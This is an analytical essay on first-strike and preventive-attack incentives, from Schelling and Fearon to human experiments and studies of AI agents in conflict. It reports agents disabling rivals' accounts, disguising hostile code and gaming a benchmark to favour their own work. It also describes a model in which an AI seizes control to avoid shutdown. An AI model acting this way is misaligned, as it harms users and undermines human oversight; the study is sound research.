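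The model then lets the two groups form slightly different estimates of what peace is worth. A group with a low enough estimate attacks whatever it expects of its rival. A group with a somewhat higher estimate must worry that its rival has one of those low ones, and the worry passes up the scale. Somewhere there is a borderline estimate at which a group is torn between peace and attack. A group at the borderline thinks its rival is about as likely to be below the line as above it, so it faces roughly a one-half chance of attack. Peace survives only if a group can tolerate that much risk, which means that the threshold derived earlier must be above 0.5. For two equally strong groups, this is the condition

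P − F > W − S.

It applies even when the errors in their estimates are vanishingly small. In the starting case, P − F is 2, which is less than W − S at 3, so peace collapses. Backups reduce W − S to 1, and peace survives.

Weapons make war more destructive, which lowers F and discourages attack. But they may also hurt the victim of a surprise attack the most, which widens the gap between W and S and gives each side more reason to strike first. The made-up numbers below illustrate both effects, with P at 10 throughout.

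| Weapons on both sides | F | W | S | P − F | W − S | Does peace survive small doubts? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 8 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | Yes |
| Intermediate | 7 | 2 | −3 | 3 | 5 | No |
| Overwhelming | −20 | −21 | −22 | 30 | 1 | Yes |

Chassang and Padro i Miquel think this could explain why nuclear weapons seem to have prevented direct fighting in the Cold War while semi-automatic weapons have fuelled civil wars in Africa. The bottom row assumes that overwhelming weapons make fighting on equal terms about as bad as suffering a surprise attack. This is often not true of attacks on accounts. A delegate that suspends its rival's accounts may be unharmed while the rival loses everything, which is much closer to the middle row.

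In this model, unequal strength can reduce the incentive to strike first. When one side is far stronger, it has little to fear from a surprise attack, and the weaker side has little to gain by launching one. But the weaker side must still be able to do enough harm that attacking it is not worthwhile.

Outside help that arrives late can encourage or discourage an attack. Suppose a cloud provider promises to restore every suspended account after a week. The promise makes attacking more tempting by shortening the fight for the attacker, but it also limits what the victim can lose. In the model, it favours peace if the victim would otherwise keep falling behind, but it may only protect the attacker if the victim would have recovered on its own and hit back.

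### Surviving the first blow

Schelling's remedy for the fear of surprise attack was to ensure that both sides could retaliate. In a gunfight in a Western, either man can kill the other, so each wants to draw first. If both were sure to live long enough to return fire with a steady aim, neither would gain by drawing first. The ability to retaliate after being attacked is called *second-strike capability*, and the number of weapons a side has is a poor measure of it. Schelling reckoned that 200 bombers that are safe from attack may be worth as much as 2,000 that each have a 10% chance of surviving.

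A delegate needs to preserve both its ability to resume work after an attack, which raises its own S, and its ability to retaliate, which lowers its rival's F. In the starting case, retaliation that cut F from 8 to 4 would raise the rival's threshold from 0.40 to 0.67, exactly as much as the backups did. Retaliation and backups together would raise it to 0.86. An offline copy of Ada's records helps her delegate only to resume work. To retaliate, it would also need somewhere to run, money, and a way to impose a loss on Ben that does not depend on the accounts his delegate has just closed.

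Dispersed copies add safety quickly if they fail independently. Suppose an attack has a 50% chance of destroying any one copy. With five copies, at least one survives 97% of the time. Now suppose that all five are held by the same cloud provider, and that Ben's delegate has a 30% chance of getting Ada's whole account there suspended. The chance that anything survives drops to 68%, and five more copies with that provider would raise it only to 70%. Storing the copies with different companies is no better if one stolen password can delete them all. (A supplier that *both* delegates need is a different matter, since bringing it down would hurt the attacker too.)

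Shared flaws are a bigger problem for software than for missiles. Schelling calculated how many missiles an attacker would need to leave its victim with fewer than 100, if each had an even chance of destroying its target. The attacker would need just over 200 missiles against a force of 200, but more than 2,400 against a force of 800. Large numbers favoured the defender because each shot used up one of the attacker's missiles. But an attacker that finds a flaw in an AI model can use it against every copy with almost no extra effort. Ten identical copies may then be little safer than one, and Ada would do better with two delegates built on different models.

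The means of retaliation should also be useless for a first strike. Schelling considered a weapon that can hurt people but can't damage the other side's forces "profoundly defensive", because its owner gains nothing by using it first. He compared the nuclear balance to the old practice of exchanging hostages. For example, Ada's delegate might have the right to cancel a contract that Ben's business depends on, but no access to the accounts of Ben's delegate. Ada's delegate could then punish an attack but not prevent retaliation by attacking first.

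Schelling thought that Americans might welcome Soviet missile submarines that nobody could find, since a rival that feels safe has less reason to strike first. A submarine can deter without revealing its position. Ada could get some of the same benefit by having an auditor confirm that her delegate recovered from a test shutdown, without disclosing where the delegate's copies are kept.

### Why a first-strike advantage need not lead to war

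The *first-strike advantage*, F − S, is how much a side gains by attacking first rather than second. In *Crisis Stability in the Nuclear Age*, Powell (1989) examines crises that stay peaceful despite this advantage, and argues that strategists pay too much attention to it and too little to the other conditions for peace. The threshold formula supports his argument, because the same advantage can produce different thresholds. When the attacker loses almost nothing by striking, the advantage is 9.5 and the threshold is 0.14. If F were 8 and S were −1.5, the advantage would still be 9.5, but the threshold would be 0.31.

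The choice between striking and holding back also leaves out giving way. Suppose Ada's delegate can end the crisis by handing over something Ben's delegate wants, which gives it a payoff of 6. In the starting case, holding back and striking are both worth 6 when *q* is 0.40. Holding back is best when *q* is lower than that, and giving way is best when it is higher. Striking is never the best choice, even though the first-strike advantage is still 8.

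Giving way works for delegates only if it ends the danger. Ben's delegate might take the concession and then strike or demand more, as a greedy agent would in the deterrence model. Ada may also not have authorized her delegate to concede anything, which would leave it in the same position as the man on the stairs.

The danger of a first strike may make the parties more careful. *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict* (Trager, 2024) presents a model in which an incentive to strike first with nuclear weapons makes conventional war much less likely. Delegates might similarly avoid minor provocations, such as suspending an account for an hour, if they knew that a provocation could set off a disabling attack. But they would still face that attack if their caution failed.

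Preemptive wars between states have also been rare, which is a different reason for doubt. In his 1995 article *Exploding the Powder Keg Myth: Preemptive Wars Almost Never Happen*, the political scientist Dan Reiter counted only three since 1816: the First World War, China's entry into the Korean War in 1950, and the Arab-Israeli war of 1967.

Bargaining theory suggests why preemptive wars are so rare. According to Game Theory 101's *Preemptive War*, they occur only when the advantage of striking first outweighs the costs of fighting, which seldom happens. Suppose two delegates are disputing computing time worth 100. Whichever strikes first has a 70% chance of taking all of it, and a fight costs each side 25. Striking first is then worth 45, so both would accept any split that gives each of them at least 45. If a fight cost only 15, striking first would be worth 55 to each, and no division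 of 100 could satisfy both. Even when a deal is possible, a first-strike advantage reduces the range of splits both sides would accept. If striking first gave no advantage, each side had a 50% chance of winning, and a fight again cost 25, each would accept any share above 25.

States usually suffer serious harm when they fight. War kills their soldiers, wrecks their cities, and may lose them allies if they look like the aggressor. A delegate that can suspend its rival with one command could easily avoid comparable harm. Reiter's count of preemptive wars is therefore weak evidence about delegates that can disable a rival with little harm to themselves. It is better evidence where victims recover quickly and can trace an attack to the principal behind it, because an attacker then faces harm more like what states face. Delegates might also get into far more crises than states do, so preemptive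 attacks could be numerous even if very few crises led to one.

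## Attacking a rival before it grows stronger

Preventive attacks seem to be more common than preemptive ones, at least among states. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) cites A. J. P. Taylor's claim that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. Unlike a preemptive attacker, a preventive attacker may not expect to be attacked. In Fearon's account, it attacks because it fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger.

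Suppose Ben is about to move his delegate to a much better model, and Ada's delegate knows this. Ben's delegate has no plan to attack, now or later. But the two delegates regularly divide resources such as computing time and delivery slots, and what each can demand depends on how well it would do in a fight. After the upgrade, Ben's delegate will demand more, and Ada's will have to agree. If Ada's delegate is ever going to fight, it has a better chance of winning before the upgrade.

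Unlike the parties to a spiral, each delegate knows the other's strength and motives. Both also know that fighting is wasteful. The trouble is a *commitment problem*. Ben's delegate is willing to promise not to exploit its future strength, but nobody can hold it to the promise.

### The condition for a preventive attack

Suppose that in every period the delegates have a prize worth 1 to divide, such as a month's computing time. A payoff next period is worth *d* times as much as the same payoff now. If they fight, the winner takes the whole prize from then on, and the war reduces the payoff of Ada's delegate by *c* per period. Ada's delegate wins with probability *p* if they fight now and *p*′ if they fight in any later period.

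Attacking now gives Ada's delegate p − c per period on average. If it waits, the most it can get this period is the whole prize. After that, Ben's delegate will leave it only what it could get by fighting, which is p′ − c per period. It therefore attacks if

(p − c)/(1 − d) > 1 + d(p′ − c)/(1 − d).

With d = 0.9, c = 0.1 and p = 0.7, attacking is worth 0.6/0.1 = 6. If the upgrade will cut Ada's delegate's chance of winning to 0.4, waiting is worth at most 1 + 0.9 × 0.3/0.1 = 3.7, so the delegate attacks. If its chance will fall only to 0.66, waiting is worth up to 6.04, and it holds back.

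Both delegates would prefer a deal to this war. Suppose the war also lowers the payoff to Ben's delegate by 0.1 per period. Fighting is then worth 6 to Ada's delegate and 2 to Ben's, out of a prize worth 10. If Ben's delegate let Ada's keep 0.65 of the prize permanently, they would get 6.5 and 3.5. But after the upgrade, Ada's delegate would settle for 0.3 rather than fight, so Ben's would have no reason to keep giving it 0.65. Fearon points out that the declining side, here Ada's delegate, also has a commitment problem. If it could bind itself to fight later rather than accept worse terms, the upgrade would not weaken its bargaining position, and it would not need to attack now.

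This condition assumes that the rising side dictates the terms. In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) lets the declining side make the offers, so that it keeps whatever the delegates save by not fighting. War then requires a bigger shift. The table shows how far Ada's delegate must expect its chance of winning to fall from 0.7 before it attacks, if war reduces each side's payoff by 0.1 per period.

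| Who sets the terms | Attack if p′ is below (d = 0.9) | Attack if p′ is below (d = 0.99) |
|---|---|---|
| The rising side (Fearon) | 0.656 | 0.696 |
| The declining side (Powell) | 0.456 | 0.496 |

More patient delegates are quicker to attack, because one good period does less to make up for a permanent loss. But in this example, who sets the terms matters much more than patience.

Powell's general rule is that war follows when the amount the rising side can secure by fighting grows, from one period to the next, by more than peace would save. Ben's delegate can secure 2 by fighting now. If its chance of winning rises to 0.6, it can secure 5 next period, which is worth 4.5 now. The gain of 2.5 exceeds the 2 that peace would save, so Ada's delegate attacks. If the chance rises only to 0.5, the gain is 1.6 and peace holds.

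The same rule applies to first-strike advantages. A delegate that keeps negotiating when it could strike gives its rival the chance to strike first, which shifts power to the rival.

### Concessions that change the balance

Some of the things rivals bargain over also make whoever holds them stronger. In 1939, Finland refused to cede a few tiny islands to the Soviet Union, partly because it thought that Stalin would use them to press for more. War followed, although both sides apparently wanted to avoid it. Powell describes later work in which Fearon found that such bargaining need not end in war if small concessions cause only small changes in strength. War becomes a danger when a single concession, such as a mountain pass, can shift the balance sharply. Powell adds that the shift must be fairly large to cause war if fighting destroys a fixed share of the prize. Ada's delegate can hand over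 computing time an hour at a time, but it can't hand over administrator rights gradually, so conceding them could cause such a shift.

Powell also notes that, even without a shift in power, a party may have a motive to attack because eliminating a rival can be cheaper than deterring it for ever. In 1953, President Eisenhower wrote that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might force the United States to consider starting a war at the best available moment. In Powell's model, at least one of two very patient states prefers war if fighting would destroy less than the two spend on defence. But the winner in this model no longer needs any defence, whereas a delegate with many other rivals would still need some, and so would save much less by eliminating one of them.

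### How well the theory fits history

Germany's leaders in 1914 feared the growth of Russian power. Fearon argues that a stronger Russia could have harmed Austria and Germany without attacking anyone, by pursuing a bolder policy in the Balkans that Austria would have had to accept. Russia could not credibly promise restraint. This reasoning made German leaders more willing to risk war, but Fearon doubts that it produced the war by itself, since they seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down.

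The theory explains wars started by rising states less well, because a state that expects to be stronger later should keep the peace until then. Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, object that Germany and Japan were weak and rising when they went to war in the Second World War. Fearon's condition can therefore show that a declining delegate has a reason to attack, but it can't rule out an attack by a rising one.

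### Why strength could shift quickly among AI agents

A country usually needs years to overtake another, but Ben could replace the model behind his delegate in an evening. If Ada's supplier had nothing as good, her delegate's chance of winning might drop sharply overnight. Self-copying could have the same effect. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, note that AI systems able to copy themselves could become far more numerous than people, as well as more powerful. They also discuss an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems speed up the research that produces better AI systems. One state could then gain a decisive advantage very quickly.

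Even an unlikely shift in power can give an agent reason to attack. Suppose Ada's delegate sees a 20% chance that Ben will upgrade, which would cut its own chance of winning from 0.7 to 0.4. With d = 0.9 and Ben's delegate setting the terms, waiting is worth at most 1 + 0.9 × (0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 6) = 5.86, while attacking is worth 6. Rendall and colleagues add that AI strength, unlike planes or missiles, is hard to count. Parties may therefore disagree about who is ahead, which adds to a problem that can arise even when they judge each other's strength correctly.

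Several things could keep the shifts small. If Ada and Ben use the same supplier, both delegates can upgrade on the same day. A limit on computing power restricts how many copies either can run. If the outcome of an attack depends mostly on offline backups and keys that only people hold, a better model adds little to the chance of winning. Rendall and colleagues report that some analysts think espionage would make any lead among states short-lived. Fearon doubts that even a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, could overcome every countermeasure that protects a nuclear deterrent.

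Spreading an upgrade over several periods also helps prevent an attack. If Ada's delegate saw its chance of winning fall from 0.7 to 0.4 by no more than 0.04 per period, it would never have reason to attack, even with Ben's delegate setting the terms. Ben's delegate would have time to compensate it by leaving it most of the prize during the transition.

Fearon notes that a rising state may want to limit its new strength or transfer some of it to avoid being attacked. European powers sometimes did something similar by letting rivals make compensating gains after one of them acquired territory. Sharing strength should be easier with software than with an industrial economy, which a state can hardly copy for its rival. Ben, for example, could pay for Ada's delegate to use the same new model.

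### Models of conflict between humans and AI

Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, considers an AI with no built-in aversion to harming people. It earns a reward each period until humans shut it down, which they do with a fixed probability per period. It can instead seize control, which carries a one-off penalty but permanently removes the risk of shutdown. If the reward is 1, the discount factor is 0.99 and the risk of shutdown is 1% per period, cooperating is worth about 50 and seizing control is worth 99 minus the penalty. The AI therefore seizes control if the penalty is below about 49. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a 10% risk, that threshold falls to about 3.7. Humans who understand this have reason to shut the AI down first, so Saklakov concludes that peace can be stable only if the AI would be worse off seizing control.

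This result depends on the AI's patience and the unending risk of shutdown. It also assumes that a takeover always succeeds, which is questionable. If a failed attempt led to shutdown and trying reduced the AI's payoff by 1, the patient AI would need about a 52% chance of success to justify an attempt.

The model also rules out bargaining by fixing the risk of shutdown. If humans cut that risk from 1% to 0.1%, the most the patient AI would give up to seize control would fall from about 49 to 8. But the AI would have to believe that humans would keep the risk that low, which is Fearon's commitment problem again. The model holds strength fixed too. An AI that was growing stronger might prefer to wait, and humans would then be the declining side, with a motive for preventive attack.

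In the law article *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein model humans and AIs with conflicting goals as players in a prisoner's dilemma, where attacking means permanently disabling the other side. Their pessimistic starting point depends on each side gaining more from a successful attack than from peace. To change that, they propose giving AIs the rights to make contracts, hold property and sue for harm, so that both sides would lose valuable trade by fighting. The proposal assumes that these rights will last, which is open to question. Courts under human control can bind an AI only while humans are strong enough to enforce the rulings, and an AI that expects humans to revoke its rights has little reason to rely on them.

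### Models of races between states or developers

The LessWrong post *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's argument to states racing to build superintelligence and treats commitment problems as the more important cause of war. Other models cover why competitors would deploy an unsafe system, or how they might stop one another before they reach that point.

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, describes a "suicide region" in which rational competitors deploy a powerful AI even though each expects to lose by doing so. Suppose deployment costs 8 and has an 80% chance of being safe. If it is safe, the first to deploy wins 20 and the other gets nothing. Otherwise, both lose 100 in a catastrophe. Leading is worth 0.8 × 20 − 0.2 × 100 − 8 = −12, while following is worth −0.2 × 100 = −20, so each wants to lead. If the catastrophe's toll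 rises to 1,000, leading is worth −192 and following −200. Leading is still better by 8 because both sides suffer the same catastrophe whoever causes it.

This result depends on the rival deploying anyway, and just as unsafely. Suppose instead that if one side waits, the other may or may not deploy. If the catastrophe is a loss of 100, a competitor should deploy only if it thinks the chance that its rival would deploy anyway is above 60%. If the loss is 1,000, that threshold rises to 96%. A larger catastrophe therefore does deter deployment, as long as the other side might also wait. Tan, whose model starts with the race already under way, acknowledges a related finding by Abraham, Kavner and Moon that cooperation can be stable before a race begins if the harm from a disaster exceeds the advantage of being first.

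Tan suggests making the leader liable for unsafe deployment or giving the follower a share of the prize. In the example where a catastrophe causes a loss of 100, a share of about 42% would delay deployment until it was worthwhile for the two sides combined. Inspections help less near the end of a race. They can reassure a competitor that its rival is years from success, but if they show that the rival is about to succeed, the competitor may rush out an unsafe system of its own.

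*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, a situation in which rivals sabotage any state's bid for AI dominance. The sabotage could range from covert cyberattacks on training runs to physical strikes on data centres. The threat of preventive attack is supposed to keep the peace, because states that expect sabotage should not make the bid. Unlike nuclear deterrence, which threatens retaliation for an attack, this threat is meant to stop a rival from becoming strong enough to dominate.

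The argument depends on sabotage being fairly easy, but it is questionable whether a state could also detect the dangerous project before it succeeds and do enough damage to stop it without starting a wider war. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend clear escalation ladders, greater transparency about data centres, and building them far from cities. But if sabotage is easy, it is also tempting to use against projects that threaten nobody. If Ada's delegate can easily attack Ben's, even a modest upgrade to Ben's could be reason enough to strike.

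## Experiments with people who can strike first

It is hard to tell from history whether fear alone makes people attack, because attackers usually claim to be frightened whatever their motives. Psychologists and economists have therefore built games in which anyone who attacks a peaceful player always loses money, and counted how many people attack anyway.

### The preemptive strike game

Simunovic, Mifune and Yamagishi (2013), in *Preemptive strike*, devised the simplest of these games. Two people who know nothing about each other sit at separate computers with 1,500 yen each and play once. For 60 seconds, either can press a red button, which costs the presser 100 yen and the other player 1,000. Only the first press counts, so the slower player cannot retaliate. If neither presses, both keep all their money.

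Each player does best if nobody presses, so this is the assurance game with a race added. If both press and each is equally likely to be first, each gets 950 yen on average. By the threshold formula given earlier, pressing then earns more on average than not pressing if the other player is more than 18% likely to press.

In *Intergroup Biases in Fear-induced Aggression*, Mifune, Simunovic and Yamagishi (2017) report that almost half the players pressed the attack button, nearly all of them within the first second. Mifune, Hizen and colleagues (2016), in *Preemptive Striking in Individual and Group Conflict*, write that a player has no reason to expect an attack in this kind of game. That follows from the payoffs, but in practice many players attack anyway. If half of them press, waiting earns 1,000 yen on average and pressing earns 1,175. The players who pressed were right about the others,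 although their fear was justified only because so many people shared it.

### Fear and spite

A successful presser ends up 900 yen ahead of the victim, so some people may press out of spite, paying to leave someone else worse off. Simunovic and colleagues checked this with a version in which only one player had a button. That player had no attack to prevent, so pressing would have to come from spite or confusion. Only 1 person in 26 (4%) pressed, compared with almost half when both players had a button. The difference measures how much the other player's ability to attack matters.

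On these figures, fear accounts for more than nine-tenths of the attacks. But 26 people is a small sample, and the true rate in the one-sided version could plausibly be as high as 20%. In *The Emotional Mechanisms of Interpersonal Preemptive Behavior*, Liu, Song and Li (2022) repeated the comparison with 140 Chinese students. When both players had a button, 57% pressed it, compared with 32% of those who faced a player without one. That would make fear responsible for only about two-fifths of the attacks.

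The wording of the instructions may explain some of this, because it described pressing as a way to stop the other player from causing a loss. If players in the one-sided version read the same description, some may have pressed to protect themselves from someone who could not harm them.

Liu and colleagues got better evidence of what people wanted from a follow-up game with a blue button, which cost both players the same small amount and prevented any further attack. When both players could attack, 46% pressed the blue button and only 13% pressed the red one. Most of the attackers in the first game therefore seem to have wanted to disarm the other player, not to hurt them. In the one-sided version, 17% pressed the red button, so about the same share of people chose to do harm whether or not they were in danger. If delegates behaved like these students, most of those who would otherwise attack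 might instead use a switch that suspended both sides' administrator rights at a small loss.

Players who faced a possible attack also reported more fear, an average of 4.9 on a scale from 0 to 10, compared with 1.9 in the one-sided version. Players who reported more fear were more likely to press. But they rated their fear after choosing, so some may have reported fear to explain why they had pressed.

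### One person against three

Mifune and colleagues also ran the game with groups. They gave each of 399 students 500 yen. The side that pressed first paid 100 yen per person, and the other side lost 400 per person. Some students played alone and others in threes, who had five minutes to talk in a soundproof room before deciding. People tend to think of groups as more aggressive than individuals, so the researchers predicted more attacks by anyone who faced a group. Their test statistics imply these attack rates, each based on 50 decisions:

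| | Against one person | Against a group of three |
|---|---|---|
| One person deciding | 42% | 34% |
| Group of three deciding | 72% | 44% |

Contrary to the prediction, facing a group made no clear difference to how often individuals attacked, and groups attacked most often when they faced one person. The researchers suggest that the lone player may have seemed more dangerous to a group, because the group stood to lose 1,200 yen in total while its opponent could lose only 400. Or the groups may have expected a lone player to be frightened enough to attack.

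If the groups expected individuals to attack, they were wrong, and the individuals were wrong about the groups too. Attacking earned more in this game if the other side was more than 40% likely to attack. Only 34% of individuals attacked groups, so a group earned slightly more on average by waiting. The other two-thirds of individuals waited, although an individual facing a group would have earned about 80 yen more by attacking. Neither side could see how the other saw the situation, much as in Butterfield's version of the dilemma.

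The 72% result is tentative until someone replicates it. Kawada, Nagasawa and colleagues (2019) found in *Vasopressin enhances human preemptive strike in both males and females* that pairs playing against pairs attacked about as often as individuals playing against individuals, but did not test a pair against one person.

### Strangers from another group

The 2017 experiment by Mifune and colleagues tested whether people attack outsiders more readily than members of their own group. They sorted 176 students into two groups by whether they preferred paintings by Klee or Kandinsky. The students then played for 1,000 yen each, with costs of 100 and 500. The attack rate was 19.3% against members of their own group and 19.3% against members of the other. In the original 2013 study, the rates were 29% and 32%. The 2017 experiment was only large enough to detect a gap of about 20 percentage points,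 so it could have missed a small bias. It also had no one-sided version, so it adds little to the evidence on spite.

Groups with a real history behave differently. In *War or Peace?* (Jing, Gries and colleagues, 2017), 320 American, Chinese and Japanese students played against one anonymous person from each country, identified only by a national flag. A player who was attacked lost everything.

| Players | Extra attacks compared with their own compatriots |
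|---|---|
| Chinese | 20 points more against Japanese, 12 more against Americans |
| Japanese | 25 points more against Chinese, 11 more against Americans |
| American | No difference |

These differences match what the students expected other players to do. The Chinese students thought 34% of other Chinese would attack them, but 45% of Japanese and 46% of Americans. The Americans expected about half of the players from every country to attack. In all three countries, students who expected more attacks from foreigners were more likely to attack them.

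Most attackers switched to a blue button like the one described above when Jing and colleagues offered it, so their attacks were mainly defensive. But 24% of all the Japanese students still chose the red button against a Chinese player, and 15% of all the Chinese students still chose it against a Japanese player. Old hostility seems to have caused some attacks that fear does not explain.

A second experiment tested whether how people see an economic relationship can affect how often they attack. The researchers showed 127 American adults one of two short CNN interviews about economic ties with China. In one, the former Treasury Secretary Hank Paulson described the ties as good for both countries. In the other, the former banker Peter Kiernan presented them as a contest. The viewers then played against a Chinese and a Japanese person. Those who saw the negative interview attacked the Chinese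 player 13 percentage points more often than the Japanese one. Among those who saw the positive interview, the gap was 3 points, too small to distinguish from zero.

This evidence is only suggestive. If the interviews made no difference, chance alone would produce a pattern this strong about 7% of the time, and viewers also liked Paulson and his interview better. Fear was also not the only factor. The negative interview made people angrier about China's rise, but it did not measurably reduce their trust in the Chinese people or government.

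### Whether people attack when it pays

The payoffs varied between experiments, so the threshold did too. The table covers games between individuals, with amounts in yen.

| Experiment | Neither presses | First to press | The other player | Pressing pays if an attack is likelier than | Share who pressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simunovic and colleagues, 2013 | 1,500 | 1,400 | 500 | 18% | Almost half |
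| Mifune and colleagues, 2016 | 500 | 400 | 100 | 40% | 42% |
| Mifune and colleagues, 2017 | 1,000 | 900 | 500 | 33% | 19% |
| Kawada and colleagues, 2019 | 3,000 | 2,300 | 500 | 44% | 14% |

In the first game, a little fear was enough to justify pressing, and people pressed often. In the last two, attacking required more fear to justify, and most people did not attack, which was also the more profitable choice given how the others behaved. The 2016 game does not fit this pattern, because its threshold was high but people still attacked often. The four experiments differ in much besides their payoffs, so we cannot tell from them how closely people follow the threshold.

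Factors other than the payoffs can change how often people attack. The 14% in the last row is for people who had inhaled a saltwater spray. Among those who had inhaled vasopressin, a hormone linked to territorial defence in other animals, 31% attacked.

People may also attack less than their own expectations justify. The American students expected about half of their opponents to attack, and attacking was the better choice for anyone who expected more than 25% to do so. Jing and colleagues found that people often attacked at lower rates than they expected from others, and suggest that fairness or morality held some of them back.

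### Games that last longer

In a game with a single press, players cannot learn about each other. Abbink and de Haan (2014), in *Trust on the brink of Armageddon*, had pairs of players accumulate earnings over many rounds. In any round, one player could "deactivate" the other, who then lost all earnings so far, earned much less afterwards and could never strike back. They ran four versions to separate spite, fear of spite and trust, and found no pure spite but a strong fear of it, which matches the 2013 result. As many as 80% of players struck, according to Abbink, Dong and Huang (2019), in *Arms Races and Conflict*.

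That is far more than in the one-press game, but the two figures measure different things. Small chances of attack add up over many rounds, as in Schelling's long standoffs, so modest fear can produce a high total. Players also had more to lose as their earnings grew. But each quiet round gave them some evidence that the other player was peaceful, and Abbink and de Haan found that mutual trust could considerably reduce hostility.

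Abbink and colleagues added weapons to this game. In each of 12 rounds, players could spend one Australian dollar on a "rocket". A player with more rockets than the other could strike safely, but if both players had the same number, a strike ruined both. The researchers ran four versions with 228 students.

| Version | Pairs in which someone struck |
|---|---|
| Both see each other's rockets | 13 of 29 (45%) |
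| Rockets are hidden | 3 of 29 (10%) |
| One player starts half a rocket ahead | 21 of 30 (70%) |
| Same head start, but the players can trade | 7 of 26 (27%) |

When rockets were visible, nobody struck while the two sides were equal. One player pulled ahead in 17 pairs, and a strike followed in 13 of them. This is good evidence for Schelling's view that people hold back when a first strike cannot save them from retaliation. But players in the pairs that avoided a strike still spent about 10 dollars each on rockets, out of a possible 12. In the first two versions, 82% of buyers said they bought rockets for safety, and fewer than 5% said they wanted to deactivate someone.

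Hiding the rockets worked even better, because no player could know that a strike would be safe. In 16 of the pairs with hidden rockets, one side had more rockets at some point, and all 16 stayed peaceful. Openness can therefore be dangerous when it lets one side see that it is ahead.

In the trading version, players divided 7 dollars in each round, nearly always equally, and lost this income if either one struck. Trade cut the rate of strikes from 70% to 27%, a much clearer result than the one from interviews about trade. The drop probably came from both the income players would lose by striking and the trust that each successful deal built.

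### Small stakes and anonymous players

Players in the one-press games above could lose at most 2,500 yen, a little over 20 dollars. Someone who presses a button to protect that much might hesitate to ruin another person's business, or might be far more afraid of losing their own. The 2019 game had the largest stakes in yen and the fewest attacks, but pressing also cost nearly a quarter of a player's money, compared with 7% in the original game, so it can't show that people become more careful as the stakes rise.

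Anonymity probably both encouraged and discouraged attacks. The players had no grudges, but they also had no reputation to protect, and nobody could sue them or refuse to deal with them afterwards. Ada and Ben would know whom to blame for an attack. They might also have years of experience with each other, and the results for Chinese and Japanese students suggest that a bad history could increase attacks considerably.

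The players in the one-press games could not talk to their opponents either. Abbink, Dong and Huang (2022), in *Preventive Wars*, studied a bargaining game in which power shifts towards one side between two rounds, as in Fearon's account. Communication, repeated play and a smaller shift in power each made war less likely. But those wars are preventive, so it is unclear whether a brief exchange of messages would also make two players less likely to attack when each can strike first.

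## Experiments with AI agents in conflict

In the red-button experiments with people, psychologists could tell fear from spite because they also ran a version in which only one player had a button. Researchers have rarely made that comparison with AI agents, so the evidence for why the agents attacked has to come from the rules they played under, the reasons they wrote down, and what made them stop.

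### Three agents with incompatible orders

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes the experiment closest to the case of Ada and Ben. In each run, three copies of the same Claude model worked on separate virtual computers. The researchers told each copy to rewrite the same server program, which ran on a fourth computer, in a different programming language. At first, no copy knew that the others existed. The researchers did 120 four-hour runs for each model.

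With every model tested, the agents quickly assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose. They began to sabotage one another while protecting their own work. They disabled one another's accounts, wrote programs that kept shutting down the others' programs, and disguised hostile code as another agent's work.

A run ended in force if one agent locked the others out, in passivity if all but one refused to go on, and in truce if all agreed to stop or to settle the matter another way. With Mythos 5, one of the company's most capable models, 98% of runs ended in truce. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended in force or never settled.

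The 98% figure makes Mythos 5 look more peaceful than it was, because it measures how the conflicts ended, not whether any agent struck first. In some runs, one agent won by force, then restored the others' access before they all agreed on a truce. Anthropic notes that its Mythos models often locked other agents out before making peace, and that more capable models can take forceful action sooner.

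Attack had the advantage here, because the first agent to lock out the others could finish its work undisturbed. An agent running on the earlier Mythos Preview noticed this option and called it "very aggressive, potentially harmful to real colleagues", but weighed it against an endless fight that would leave the program unusable.

Some agents worked out that the others had conflicting instructions and were not hostile. Many of them then apologised in written notes, removed their hostile code, explained the conflict and asked for a human to step in. In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents held a contest to see which version of the program performed best. One agent, working in Rust, looked for performance measures that would seem neutral but favour Rust. The losers accepted the result and abandoned their users' instructions, which those users might not have wanted.

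The agents' goals conflicted, so fear was not the only cause of the fighting. Even an agent certain that the others would never attack it would have wanted to stop them from replacing its work. But the agents also misread one another, much as Butterfield thought statesmen did. Each mistook the others' ordinary work for deliberate obstruction, and correcting that mistake helped end the fighting.

Anthropic suspects that the models differed partly in whether they considered what the other agents were trying to do. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, which behaved worst, repeatedly failed to do so. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers did not isolate this factor, so the newer models may have made peace for other reasons, such as different training. Many of the truces also involved an appeal to a human, which would be useless under anarchy.

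A model that is too quick to see malice in a rival's actions can still be too slow to notice when a rival is lying. In another of Anthropic's tests, an agent chose routes using reports from four scouts, one of which sometimes lied, and had no warning that a scout might be unreliable. As the lies became more frequent, the accuracy of the Sonnet models fell to 0.62, while that of Mythos 5 stayed near 0.85.

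All three agents in each run were also copies of one model, and copies tend to act alike. When the researchers let agents talk while playing a repeated prisoner's dilemma, the agents all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same moment. Delegates built on different models might be less likely to escalate at the same time, but they might also find it harder to agree on a truce.

### A simulated nuclear crisis

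In the migration experiment, the agents could lose only their work. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, simulated higher stakes by having language models (AI systems trained on large amounts of text) lead rival nuclear powers. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

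Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 actions that ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, and chose a public signal and an action, which did not have to match. The side that acted more forcefully gained territory, and a side with a large enough lead won the game.

In 95% of the games, at least one side reached the level of a limited nuclear strike. Payne calls this tactical nuclear use, although the count appears to include two higher levels that are threats of a bigger strike. All-out nuclear war occurred three times, but only once because a model, Gemini, deliberately chose it.

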